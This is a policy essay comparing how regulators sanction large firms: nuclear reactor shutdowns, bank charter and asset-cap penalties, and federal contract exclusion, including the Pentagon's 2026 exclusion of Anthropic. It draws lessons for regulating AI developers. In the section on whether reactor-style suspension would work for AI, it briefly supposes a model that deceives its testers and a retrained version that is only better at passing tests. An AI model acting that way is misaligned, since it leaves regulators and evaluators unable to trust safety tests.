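In April 2005 the NRC proposed fining FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary $5.45 million, mostly because the company had restarted the reactor in 2000 without tracing and stopping the leak, according to the agency's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). In January 2006 the subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid criminal prosecution, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). A grand jury indicted three former employees. Together the two payments equaled about 6 percent of the cost of the outage.

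FirstEnergy's subsidiary admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the reactor running past the end of 2001, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*. The NRC had the legal power to revoke the subsidiary's license but did not, although it had revoked the license of a small firm, APINDE, after APINDE gave it inaccurate information. The cases differ, because APINDE's inaccuracies were in its original application and it had no qualified safety officer, but deliberately misleading the regulator about a damaged reactor is surely the more serious offense.

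The settlement barred FirstEnergy from passing the $28 million on to its electricity customers. Without such a condition, a fined company may recover the money from customers who cannot switch to another supplier.

### TEPCO

TEPCO supplies electricity to the Tokyo region, and the Japanese government has treated its survival as a national interest. In August 2002 the company admitted that it had falsified safety inspection records at its nuclear plants, in some cases to hide cracks. Its chairman and president resigned. The government suspended one reactor, Fukushima Daiichi 1, for a year because TEPCO had faked tests of its containment. By April 2003 all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were offline, many of them for inspections and repairs. Tokyo faced a possible power shortage that summer, and TEPCO began restarting reactors in May.

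In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at three TEPCO reactors in Fukushima, and about 160,000 people fled. Japan later stopped nuclear plants nationwide, including those of other companies, but it rescued TEPCO. In July 2012 a state-backed fund put ¥1 trillion, about $12.5 billion at the time, into the company and took just over half of the voting rights. The government needed someone to compensate the evacuees, clean up the ruined plant and keep Tokyo supplied with electricity, and TEPCO would have had trouble doing all this if the government had closed it.

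Even after the rescue, Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority banned TEPCO in April 2021 from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, because of flaws in the plant's protection against terrorism. One of its seven reactors, Unit 6, had passed the authority's safety screening in 2017, according to Adnkronos' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs*. The authority lifted the ban in December 2023, after TEPCO strengthened the plant's security.

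This is fairly good evidence that an independent regulator will act against a company that the state largely controls. But the whole plant had been offline since March 2012, so the ban did not reduce the electricity supply. It would have been a harder test if the plant had been running.

TEPCO also needed the consent of Niigata prefecture, where the plant stands, and got it in late 2025. It restarted Unit 6 on January 21, 2026. Shortly after midnight, an alarm sounded as operators withdrew a control rod, according to World Nuclear News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 resumes commercial operation*. Unit 6 began commercial operation on April 16, about 50 days late, and was the first TEPCO reactor to do so since the disaster.

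By this time the government had strong reasons to want the plant running again. Japan needed electricity during a global oil crisis, only 15 of its 54 reactors had restarted since 2011, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pushing for more (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, 2026). When Niigata accepted the restart, it asked the national government to confirm seven points. In November 2026, when the reactor had been running for months, officials reported that work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters and that none of the improvements at 88 places on the evacuation routes were complete (日本時事新聞, *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし*, 2026).

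The authority's security rules will delay Unit 7's operation by more than a year because TEPCO has fallen behind in building the antiterrorism facility they require, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). TEPCO has not decided what to do with the other five reactors and may dismantle Units 1 and 2, according to ANS's *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026).

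### Would this work for AI?

Nuclear regulators have closed plants but let the owners keep their licenses, much as financial regulators have let large banks keep their charters. They allow a plant to restart once the owner has made repairs and, in the American cases, changed its management. A threat to close a plant is more credible than a threat to revoke a license, because the regulator can reverse a closure and the owner bears most of the cost.

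An AI regulator could try the same thing by suspending one model and leaving the developer in business, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. How well this worked would depend partly on where the model was. A reactor stays in one place, and under a regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, the NRC can take back a company's nuclear material as soon as the agency revokes or suspends the license. A regulator could similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would be harder to withdraw one whose weights have leaked, as LLaMA's did.

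AI models would also be harder to inspect than reactors. An inspector can see corrosion in a steel cap and check whether the company has replaced it. If a model has deceived its testers, the developer can retrain it, but the regulator may struggle to tell whether the new version is honest or just better at passing the tests. Even with reactors, GAO found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or the company should do after a shutdown. The NRC learned about Peach Bottom from a tip, so it needs informants as well as inspectors. In 2026 it approved cuts of about 38 percent in the resources for routine reactor safety inspections and 50 percent for security inspections, according to Morgan Lewis.

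A long suspension would also do more damage to an AI developer than to a utility. Peach Bottom could produce as much electricity in 1989 as in 1987, so its owner got back a valuable plant. A frontier model that spent two years off the market would probably be obsolete when it returned. Developers would therefore have more reason than utilities to fear a suspension, but officials might hesitate to order one longer than a few months.

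Finally, electricity is the same whichever plant it comes from, so Philadelphia Electric could buy replacement power without disrupting its customers. Some users of a suspended AI model could switch to a rival just as easily, but others may have built their systems around that model or may need something no rival can do. If many of these users are government agencies, officials will be under pressure to end the suspension early. TEPCO's experience in 2003 suggests that this pressure grows quickly when a regulator stops everything a company runs at once. Suspending a single model would be easier to sustain, provided the developer had others its customers could use.

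## Why do large banks keep their charters after serious crimes?

Large banks keep their charters mainly because officials fear that closing one would harm everyone else. Since 1992, US law has provided for a hearing on a bank's charter after a money-laundering conviction. According to American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used*, no bank had lost its charter this way by 2024. Prosecutors have settled cases in ways that avoid the hearing. Regulators have begun to limit how large an offending bank can grow. The limit on Wells Fargo probably cost it far more than HSBC or TD Bank paid in penalties for money laundering.

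### What a charter permits, and how a bank can lose it

A charter is the license that allows a bank to take deposits from the public, lend the money out and make payments for customers. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters national banks, and the states charter others. A separate agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), insures deposits and repays customers up to $250,000 each if their bank fails. Because insured customers have little reason to rush to withdraw their money when they hear bad news, a bank that lost its insurance would struggle to keep ordinary savers.

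Most banks that lose their charters do so because they have run out of money. The chartering agency closes the bank, and the FDIC sells it or winds it up. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, the Comptroller of the Currency can also sue a solvent national bank whose directors knowingly broke the banking laws, and a federal court can then declare the charter forfeit.

The FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance for unsafe practices or violations of law, after notice and a hearing. Deposits already in the bank stay insured for between six months and two years, which gives customers time to move. But companies often keep far more than the insured limit of $250,000 in an account, and would probably leave a large bank as soon as they heard about the hearing.

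### The 1992 "death penalty"

The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 gave the OCC a way to terminate the charters of national banks convicted of certain crimes. If a court convicts a national bank under either of the two main money-laundering statutes, the Attorney General must notify the OCC. The OCC must then schedule a hearing and tell the bank that it intends to terminate the charter. After a conviction for certain lesser offenses, such as willfully failing to run an anti-money-laundering program, the OCC may hold a hearing but does not have to. The act also lets the FDIC end the deposit insurance of state-chartered banks on similar grounds.

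Bankers call charter revocation the death penalty, but only the hearing on it is automatic. Before deciding, the Comptroller must consider how much the bank's leaders knew, whether the bank had policies meant to prevent the crime, how fully it cooperated, whether it has improved its controls, and whether the local community would still have adequate banking services. These factors do not include the stability of the financial system, which has worried officials most.

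Prosecutors choose the charges, so they influence whether the OCC must hold the hearing. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but promise to drop them if the company meets certain conditions for a set period. No court convicts the company, so the OCC does not have to hold a hearing. Prosecutors used these agreements more often after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed following its indictment in 2002. U.S. Bancorp signed one in 2018 over charges that it had willfully neglected its controls.

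Prosecutors can also accept a guilty plea to a lesser offense that does not require a hearing, or charge the holding company that owns the bank, which has no charter. Riggs National Bank, which had held more than $10 million for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, pleaded guilty to such an offense in 2005. By then another bank, PNC, had agreed to buy it, and the revocation law does not apply to a buyer that acts in good faith.

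Daniel Stipano, who spent 30 years on money-laundering rules and enforcement at the OCC, told American Banker that a hearing would be very disruptive for any bank "of any consequence" and might harm the wider economy. David Weber, another former OCC official, called the regulators' record "kind of outrageous" and blamed it on their fear of putting people out of work.

Congress made the hearing compulsory, presumably so that regulators could not quietly spare a criminal bank. In practice, the requirement moved the decision from the OCC, which would have had to justify it after a hearing, to prosecutors, who can negotiate in private. Prosecutors were reluctant to trigger the penalty, like the juries in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. An AI law that tied revocation to one offense could fail for the same reason.

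### HSBC

HSBC, based in London, was one of the world's largest banks when it settled US criminal charges in December 2012. From 2006 to 2010, its American subsidiary had too few staff checking for money laundering. It gave Mexico its lowest risk rating until 2009 and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the subsidiary.

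From the mid-1990s to 2006, the wider group also sent about $660 million in forbidden payments through US banks for customers in Iran, Cuba, Sudan and other countries under sanctions. Staff deleted identifying details from the payment messages, and some messages carried notes such as "do not mention Iran".

HSBC admitted the facts, accepted a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and paid about $1.92 billion, which one analyst put at about five weeks of the bank's income. US authorities did not prosecute any of its executives or employees over these violations. HSBC's share price rose on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors had feared a harsher penalty.

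*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, is the best account of how HSBC avoided conviction. It draws on internal Treasury emails. By early September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended asking HSBC to plead guilty. On September 10, George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, copying the US Treasury Secretary. Osborne warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial "contagion" and threaten stability, particularly in Europe and Asia.

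The next day, US and British regulators discussed the case by phone. OCC staff said that after a guilty plea the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on the charter, and that they could not rule out a hearing. Officials from Britain's Financial Services Authority replied that even the threat of revocation "could result in a global financial disaster". British officials were especially worried that HSBC might lose the ability to process dollar payments. On November 7, Attorney General Eric Holder met the bank's executives and offered them a deferred prosecution.

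Holder's offer was supposedly "take-it-or-leave-it", but the bank got better terms over the following month. In the first draft, a failing score on compliance canceled an executive's bonus for the year. The final version said only that a failing score "could" cancel the bonus, and it applied only to senior executives.

The House staff concluded that the Justice Department's leaders overruled their own specialists because they feared for the financial system, and that British pressure played a significant role. The staff were Republicans investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted their report. The department also gave them no documents, so they had to infer Holder's reasons from what Treasury officials heard.

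Still, they were probably right about the department's motive. Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that the size of some institutions made it "difficult for us to prosecute them", though he said two months later that banks were "not too big to jail".

It is less clear that a prosecution would have endangered the financial system. When the Justice Department asked the Treasury about the likely effects, the Treasury answered that it could not offer "any meaningful assessment". The most alarming forecasts came from British officials, who had an interest in protecting a British bank. An AI regulator could face the same difficulty, because a developer, its customers and its home government would know the most about the harm from a shutdown and would have reason to exaggerate it.

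### TD Bank

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion and the tenth largest bank in the US, pleaded guilty and still kept its charter. From January 2018 to April 2024, its automated system did not monitor 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. Senior executives had put low costs ahead of adequate controls. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, and five employees helped one of them.

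In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, neglect its controls and file inaccurate reports on cash transactions. Its US holding company pleaded guilty to neglecting the controls and filing inaccurate reports. The two companies agreed to pay about $3.09 billion in total and to accept independent monitors.

Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that prosecutors had designed these pleas to spare the bank a hearing. Warren (2024) pointed out that convicting the bank of money laundering itself would have required a hearing, and convicting it of the other two offenses would have allowed one. Instead, the bank admitted only to conspiracy, and the company that admitted to the other offenses had no charter.

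The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) charging document supports Warren on the law. Prosecutors charged the bank under the general federal conspiracy statute, which is not on the list of offenses that lead to a hearing. They could have charged the same agreement under the conspiracy clause of a money-laundering statute that is on the list, which would have made a hearing compulsory.

In a reply to Warren that December, the U.S. Department of Justice said it had consulted the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and Canada's bank regulator. It listed harm to employees, shareholders and the public among the factors prosecutors must consider, but did not say whether the prospect of a hearing had affected the charges. It stressed that no bank this large had ever pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law. Prosecutors were therefore harder on TD than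 on HSBC, but stopped just short of putting the charter at risk.

According to an OCC (2024) fact sheet, the agency capped the total assets of TD's two US banks at their September 30, 2024 level. If TD misses the deadlines for fixing its controls, the OCC can make it cut those assets by up to 7 percent, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year of delay. TD also needs the agency's consent to open a branch. Before paying dividends, its board must certify that the bank is spending enough on fixing its controls.

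Two years after the 2024 penalties, TD is doing well. The group earned C$4.2 billion in its latest quarter, roughly as much as the penalties. It spent $561 million on US remediation in 2026 and expects the work to continue in 2027, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). It also plans to open 100 new American branches by the end of 2028 if regulators agree.

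### Banks that did close

Some banks have closed after money-laundering scandals. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was registered in Luxembourg and had its main offices in London and branches in about 70 countries. In January 1990 it pleaded guilty in Florida to laundering drug money, paid about $15 million and stayed open. Regulators in several countries jointly closed it in July 1991, after its auditors reported that it had hidden huge losses through fraud. Its majority owners in Abu Dhabi, who had been planning a rescue, objected.

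ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, closed because it was about to lose access to dollars. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused it of making money laundering central to its business and of handling payments linked to North Korea's weapons program. The Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for it. ABLV denied the accusations, but its customers withdrew about €600 million within days. The European Central Bank (ECB) declared that it was failing, and EU authorities decided that its closure would not endanger the financial system. Its shareholders voted to liquidate it, and the ECB withdrew its license that July.

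| Bank | Approximate assets | Home authorities and owners | Role in the financial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2012 (kept its charter) | $2.7 trillion | British ministers and regulators warned the US about the consequences | Processed dollar payments worldwide |
| TD Bank, 2024 (kept its charter) | $430 billion in the US | US prosecutors consulted Canada's regulator | Tenth-largest US bank |
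| BCCI, 1991 (closed) | $20 billion | Owners in Abu Dhabi wanted a rescue, but Luxembourg and Britain joined the closure | Other large banks could do without it |
| ABLV, 2018 (closed) | €3.6 billion | Neither Latvia nor the ECB rescued it | Served mostly foreign customers |

HSBC was more than 100 times as large as BCCI, but size cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike HSBC, BCCI was insolvent and ABLV was running out of cash, so their regulators were closing banks that were already failing. Neither case shows that a government will revoke the charter of a healthy bank as a punishment.

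Support from a bank's home country also helped, but only when it came from officials who could influence the decision. Abu Dhabi could put money into BCCI but had no power over the regulators in London and Luxembourg. Britain's finance minister and regulator supported HSBC, and the US needed to work with both.

ABLV's collapse also gives some support to the British warning of 2012, because customers fled when the US had only proposed a penalty. But most of its depositors were foreign companies, which could move their money quickly and had more to lose than insured savers. An AI developer has no depositors, so it could not fail in quite this way, but its business customers might start moving to a rival as soon as a regulator announced a hearing.

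### The Wells Fargo asset cap

Wells Fargo is the best evidence that a regulator can punish a very large bank severely without closing it. Its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets, its size at the end of 2017. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and pay for an outside review of the changes. The Fed also made it replace three board members, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

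Wells Fargo's executives thought they would meet the Federal Reserve's conditions for lifting the asset cap by the end of 2018, but the cap lasted more than seven years. In May 2018, the bank's treasurer said the cap would reduce net income by less than $100 million, down from an earlier forecast of up to $400 million, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Says Fed Asset Cap Isn't as Painful as It Thought* (2018).

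Bloomberg estimated that the asset cap had cost Wells Fargo $4 billion in profit by 2020, assuming the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as the industry average (reported in Banking Dive). Refinitiv (2023) published a calculation that the bank could have added $650 billion in assets if it had kept pace with the other largest banks. At its usual return of about 1 percent, those assets would have earned $6.5 billion a year. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the cap had cost the bank more than $36 billion in profit by one measure, nearly 12 times what TD agreed to pay.

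These figures may be too high, because they compare Wells Fargo with banks that had no recent scandal. In 2018 Wells Fargo was below the cap anyway, partly because its deposits and loans were growing slowly. But the $4 billion estimate left out what the bank spent on its overhaul. Even if the true cost was half the largest estimate, the cap was among the most expensive penalties any company has faced.

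The cap also affected customers by limiting how much the bank could lend during the pandemic. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reported that net interest income fell 18 percent in the second quarter of 2020. The chief financial officer thought the fall might have been half as large if the bank could have grown. In April 2020 the Fed relaxed the cap for loans under emergency programs for smaller businesses. The Fed could make this exception and keep the rest of the cap in place, whereas revoking the charter would have left the bank unable to lend at all.

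Wells Fargo's chief executive, Tim Sloan, resigned in 2019. His successor, Charlie Scharf, came from outside the bank and spent more than five years fixing its problems. In June 2025, after outside reviews and its own assessment, the Fed's board voted unanimously to lift the cap on the bank's growth. Fed governor Michael Barr credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision", as quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The Fed ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026. That left Wells Fargo with one regulatory order, down from more than a dozen, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

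The cap was probably only part of the reason for these changes, since the bank was under those other orders too. But the cap gave it an unusually strong reason to finish the work, because it lost more growth the longer the repairs took. A bank that has paid a fine has no further penalty to avoid.

The Fed also found the cap easy to sustain, because it stayed in place until the Fed voted to end it. Savers kept their accounts, and shareholders bore most of the cost. A limit on the computing power an AI developer can use might have some of the same advantages.

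### Do these sanctions deter other banks?

HSBC's settlement did not deter TD from breaking the law. Prosecutors dated TD's failures from January 2014, about a year after HSBC agreed to what was then a record payment. TD kept neglecting its controls after the Fed capped Wells Fargo's assets in 2018, though its executives may have thought such caps were only for banks that cheated their customers. TD had also received earlier warnings of its own, including a consumer regulator's 2020 order to pay $122 million over illegal overdraft fees.

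But in all these cases, a bank broke the law and the public found out. A bank that hired more investigators because of HSBC's $1.92 billion payment would not appear among them. To measure deterrence, a researcher would need to know how many banks improved their controls after each penalty, and how many would have done so anyway. The cases also cannot show how banks would respond if regulators revoked a large bank's charter for money laundering, because regulators have not done so.

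The Wells Fargo cap is somewhat better evidence about reform, because the Fed lifted it only after it and outside reviewers had checked the bank's work, but it is a single case. TD's cap will provide a second. The OCC can increase the pressure on TD by making it shrink, which the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo did not do automatically. TD's profits suggest that its cap has hurt less so far than Wells Fargo's did.

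Prosecutors could also deter bankers by charging them personally. *Too big to fail, too big to jail*, a study of the HSBC agreement, argues that the danger to the financial system comes from punishing institutions, so it is no reason to spare individuals. A court can imprison an executive without closing any accounts. Ni (2026) reported in *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* that two former TD employees received prison sentences in July 2026 for helping move nearly half a billion dollars through the bank. Both were mid-level staff, and senior bankers have less reason to worry as long as prosecutors charge no one above that level.

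## Does exclusion from government contracts work as a punishment?

Losing government contracts can cost a company a great deal, but agencies seldom keep excluding a large supplier they need. US procurement rules also forbid agencies to use exclusion as a punishment. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. It did this under two other laws, which are meant to protect government systems from tampering. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly anyway, and officials kept asking for its help.

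### How suspension and debarment work

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing, gives agencies two ways to exclude a contractor. They can suspend a firm during an investigation or court case if they have adequate evidence of wrongdoing and need to act at once. A suspension can last no more than 18 months unless legal proceedings have begun. Debarment requires stronger evidence, such as a conviction, and generally lasts no more than three years. Both normally apply across the executive branch.

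The main test for debarring a firm is "present responsibility", or whether the government can now trust the firm to deal honestly and do the work. An agency may debar a firm convicted of fraud or bribery, but it does not have to. The official in charge also considers whether the firm cooperated, disciplined the people responsible and improved its controls. A firm that committed a serious crime and then reformed can therefore pass the test.

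These rules follow from the purpose of debarment, which is to protect the government as a buyer. They give a firm a strong reason to reform once an agency has caught it, but they do less to deter misconduct, because executives can expect the firm to keep its contracts if it reforms quickly.

The rules also limit the effect of exclusion. An agency must normally explain why it proposes to debar a firm and give it 30 days to respond, though the firm cannot usually win new contracts in the meantime. Existing contracts can continue, and an agency head can waive the ban if there is a compelling reason to buy from that firm.

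### Suppliers that escaped or shortened exclusion

Siemens, the German engineering group, pleaded guilty in December 2008 after paying bribes in many countries, and agreed to pay American and German authorities about $1.6 billion. The parent company admitted to false accounts and weak internal controls, but not to bribery. European rules required public buyers to exclude companies convicted of corruption, so the choice of charge mattered, as it later did for TD Bank. In the US, the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the military, declared when Siemens entered its plea that the company was still a responsible contractor.

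A drug company convicted of health care fraud can no longer sell to Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, mostly for promoting the painkiller Bextra for uses that regulators had not approved. It avoided exclusion because a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty in its place. CNN reported in 2010 that this subsidiary was a shell that had never sold a pill, so Pfizer lost no sales when it was excluded. Prosecutors told CNN that excluding Pfizer itself would have hurt employees who had done nothing wrong and cut off patients' access to its medicines.

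BP lost access to new federal contracts for about 15 months. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended it in November 2012, two weeks after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. BP was one of the Pentagon's largest fuel suppliers, and its existing contracts continued. The agency lifted the suspension in March 2014, when BP agreed to five years of outside checks on its safety and ethics. Within days BP was bidding for new drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico.

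The US Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space businesses in July 2003 because employees had obtained a rival's documents during a competition for rocket launches. It also took away launches worth about $1 billion. The suspension lasted 20 months but left the rest of Boeing free to sell to the government.

Two decades later Boeing faced a criminal case over two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people. In July 2024 it agreed to plead guilty to fraud, which would have given agencies grounds to debar the whole company. A judge rejected the deal that December. In March 2025, with the case still open, the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter jet, and two months later prosecutors agreed to drop the charge. Only a few companies can build such an aircraft for the military, and excluding Boeing would have left even fewer.

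In *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011), Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner found that the government hardly ever debarred companies punished for bribing foreign officials, even as fines rose. They argued that a large contractor can treat a fine as a cost of doing business but would fear losing federal contracts. In their view, officials held back because the government depended on these companies.

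They were probably right about fines. But a firm that expects debarment to follow a guilty plea will fight the charges harder and be slower to report its own crimes. A company like Lockheed Martin, which makes most of its sales to the US government, also has the most to lose from exclusion but is one of the companies the government would find hardest to replace, a problem that tougher officials could not solve.

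### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

Until 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Throughout this period, the contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

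In fall 2025, while discussing a new deployment with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up all but two of its restrictions.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders, not suppliers, should set the limits on military operations.

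On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of making Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

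The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, from renting Anthropic the computers it depends on.

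Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. Unlike a debarment, the designation had no end date.

The Pentagon's reasons came mostly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and might disable or alter the model during combat. He later explained the first claim by saying that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to their limits.

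Anthropic answered that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested every new version before using it. Amodei had told officials before the designation that he had no objection to the operation. In court, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might shut down a model mid-operation and argued instead that it might secretly corrupt a future version.

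The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over contract terms that the company had defended partly as safety measures. It did not accuse Anthropic of a safety violation, such as releasing a dangerous model, misleading a regulator or breaking its own safety framework.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that challenges under the newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the use of the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, and the orders of February 27 in a trial court in San Francisco.

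| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on threats to military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The heads of the Pentagon and the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25) |
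| Effect on Anthropic | Designation struck down | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law, the President's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her final ruling on August 27 almost entirely favored Anthropic. She held that the law covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain, as the law required, why milder measures would not work. The ordinary debarment rules, for example, already restrict subcontracts over $45,000 with excluded firms.

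Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticizing government policy and by punishing the company without first giving it a chance to respond. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she accepted that it could choose any AI supplier.

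The appeals court was more deferential from the start. On April 8, with the United States at war with Iran, it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

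On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile acts. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as roughly to control something skillfully, and concluded that the law was about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as CCIA quotes the opinion.

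Katsas also thought the military risk was real. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim that Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk merely because it can enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Many ordinary software licenses could meet that standard.

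The two courts can interpret the word "risk" differently without contradicting each other, because the newer law does not mention adversaries. Lin was also judging a much wider set of measures, including a government-wide ban that no procurement law clearly provided for. But the courts considered largely the same events and reached opposite conclusions on whether the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. A later court will have to decide which was right.

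The government's supporters think the wider principle matters more than the wording. The think tank AFPI, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to end a contract, but less clearly a reason to label the supplier a security risk, since Anthropic had offered to leave.

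On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

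### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Its largest known agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. Losing the whole agreement would have cost it about 0.15 percent of that quarter's revenue.

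It is unclear how much of this work Anthropic lost. According to Clearinghouse, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company after the designation. But in the San Francisco case, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Lin replied that this was because she had blocked the orders.

Anthropic was much more worried about private customers. It told the court that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". That figure is a forecast, although Reuters reported that Anthropic said it had already lost billions. The forecast also assumes that the full ban would remain in place, but it lasted only from February 27 until Lin's order of March 26.

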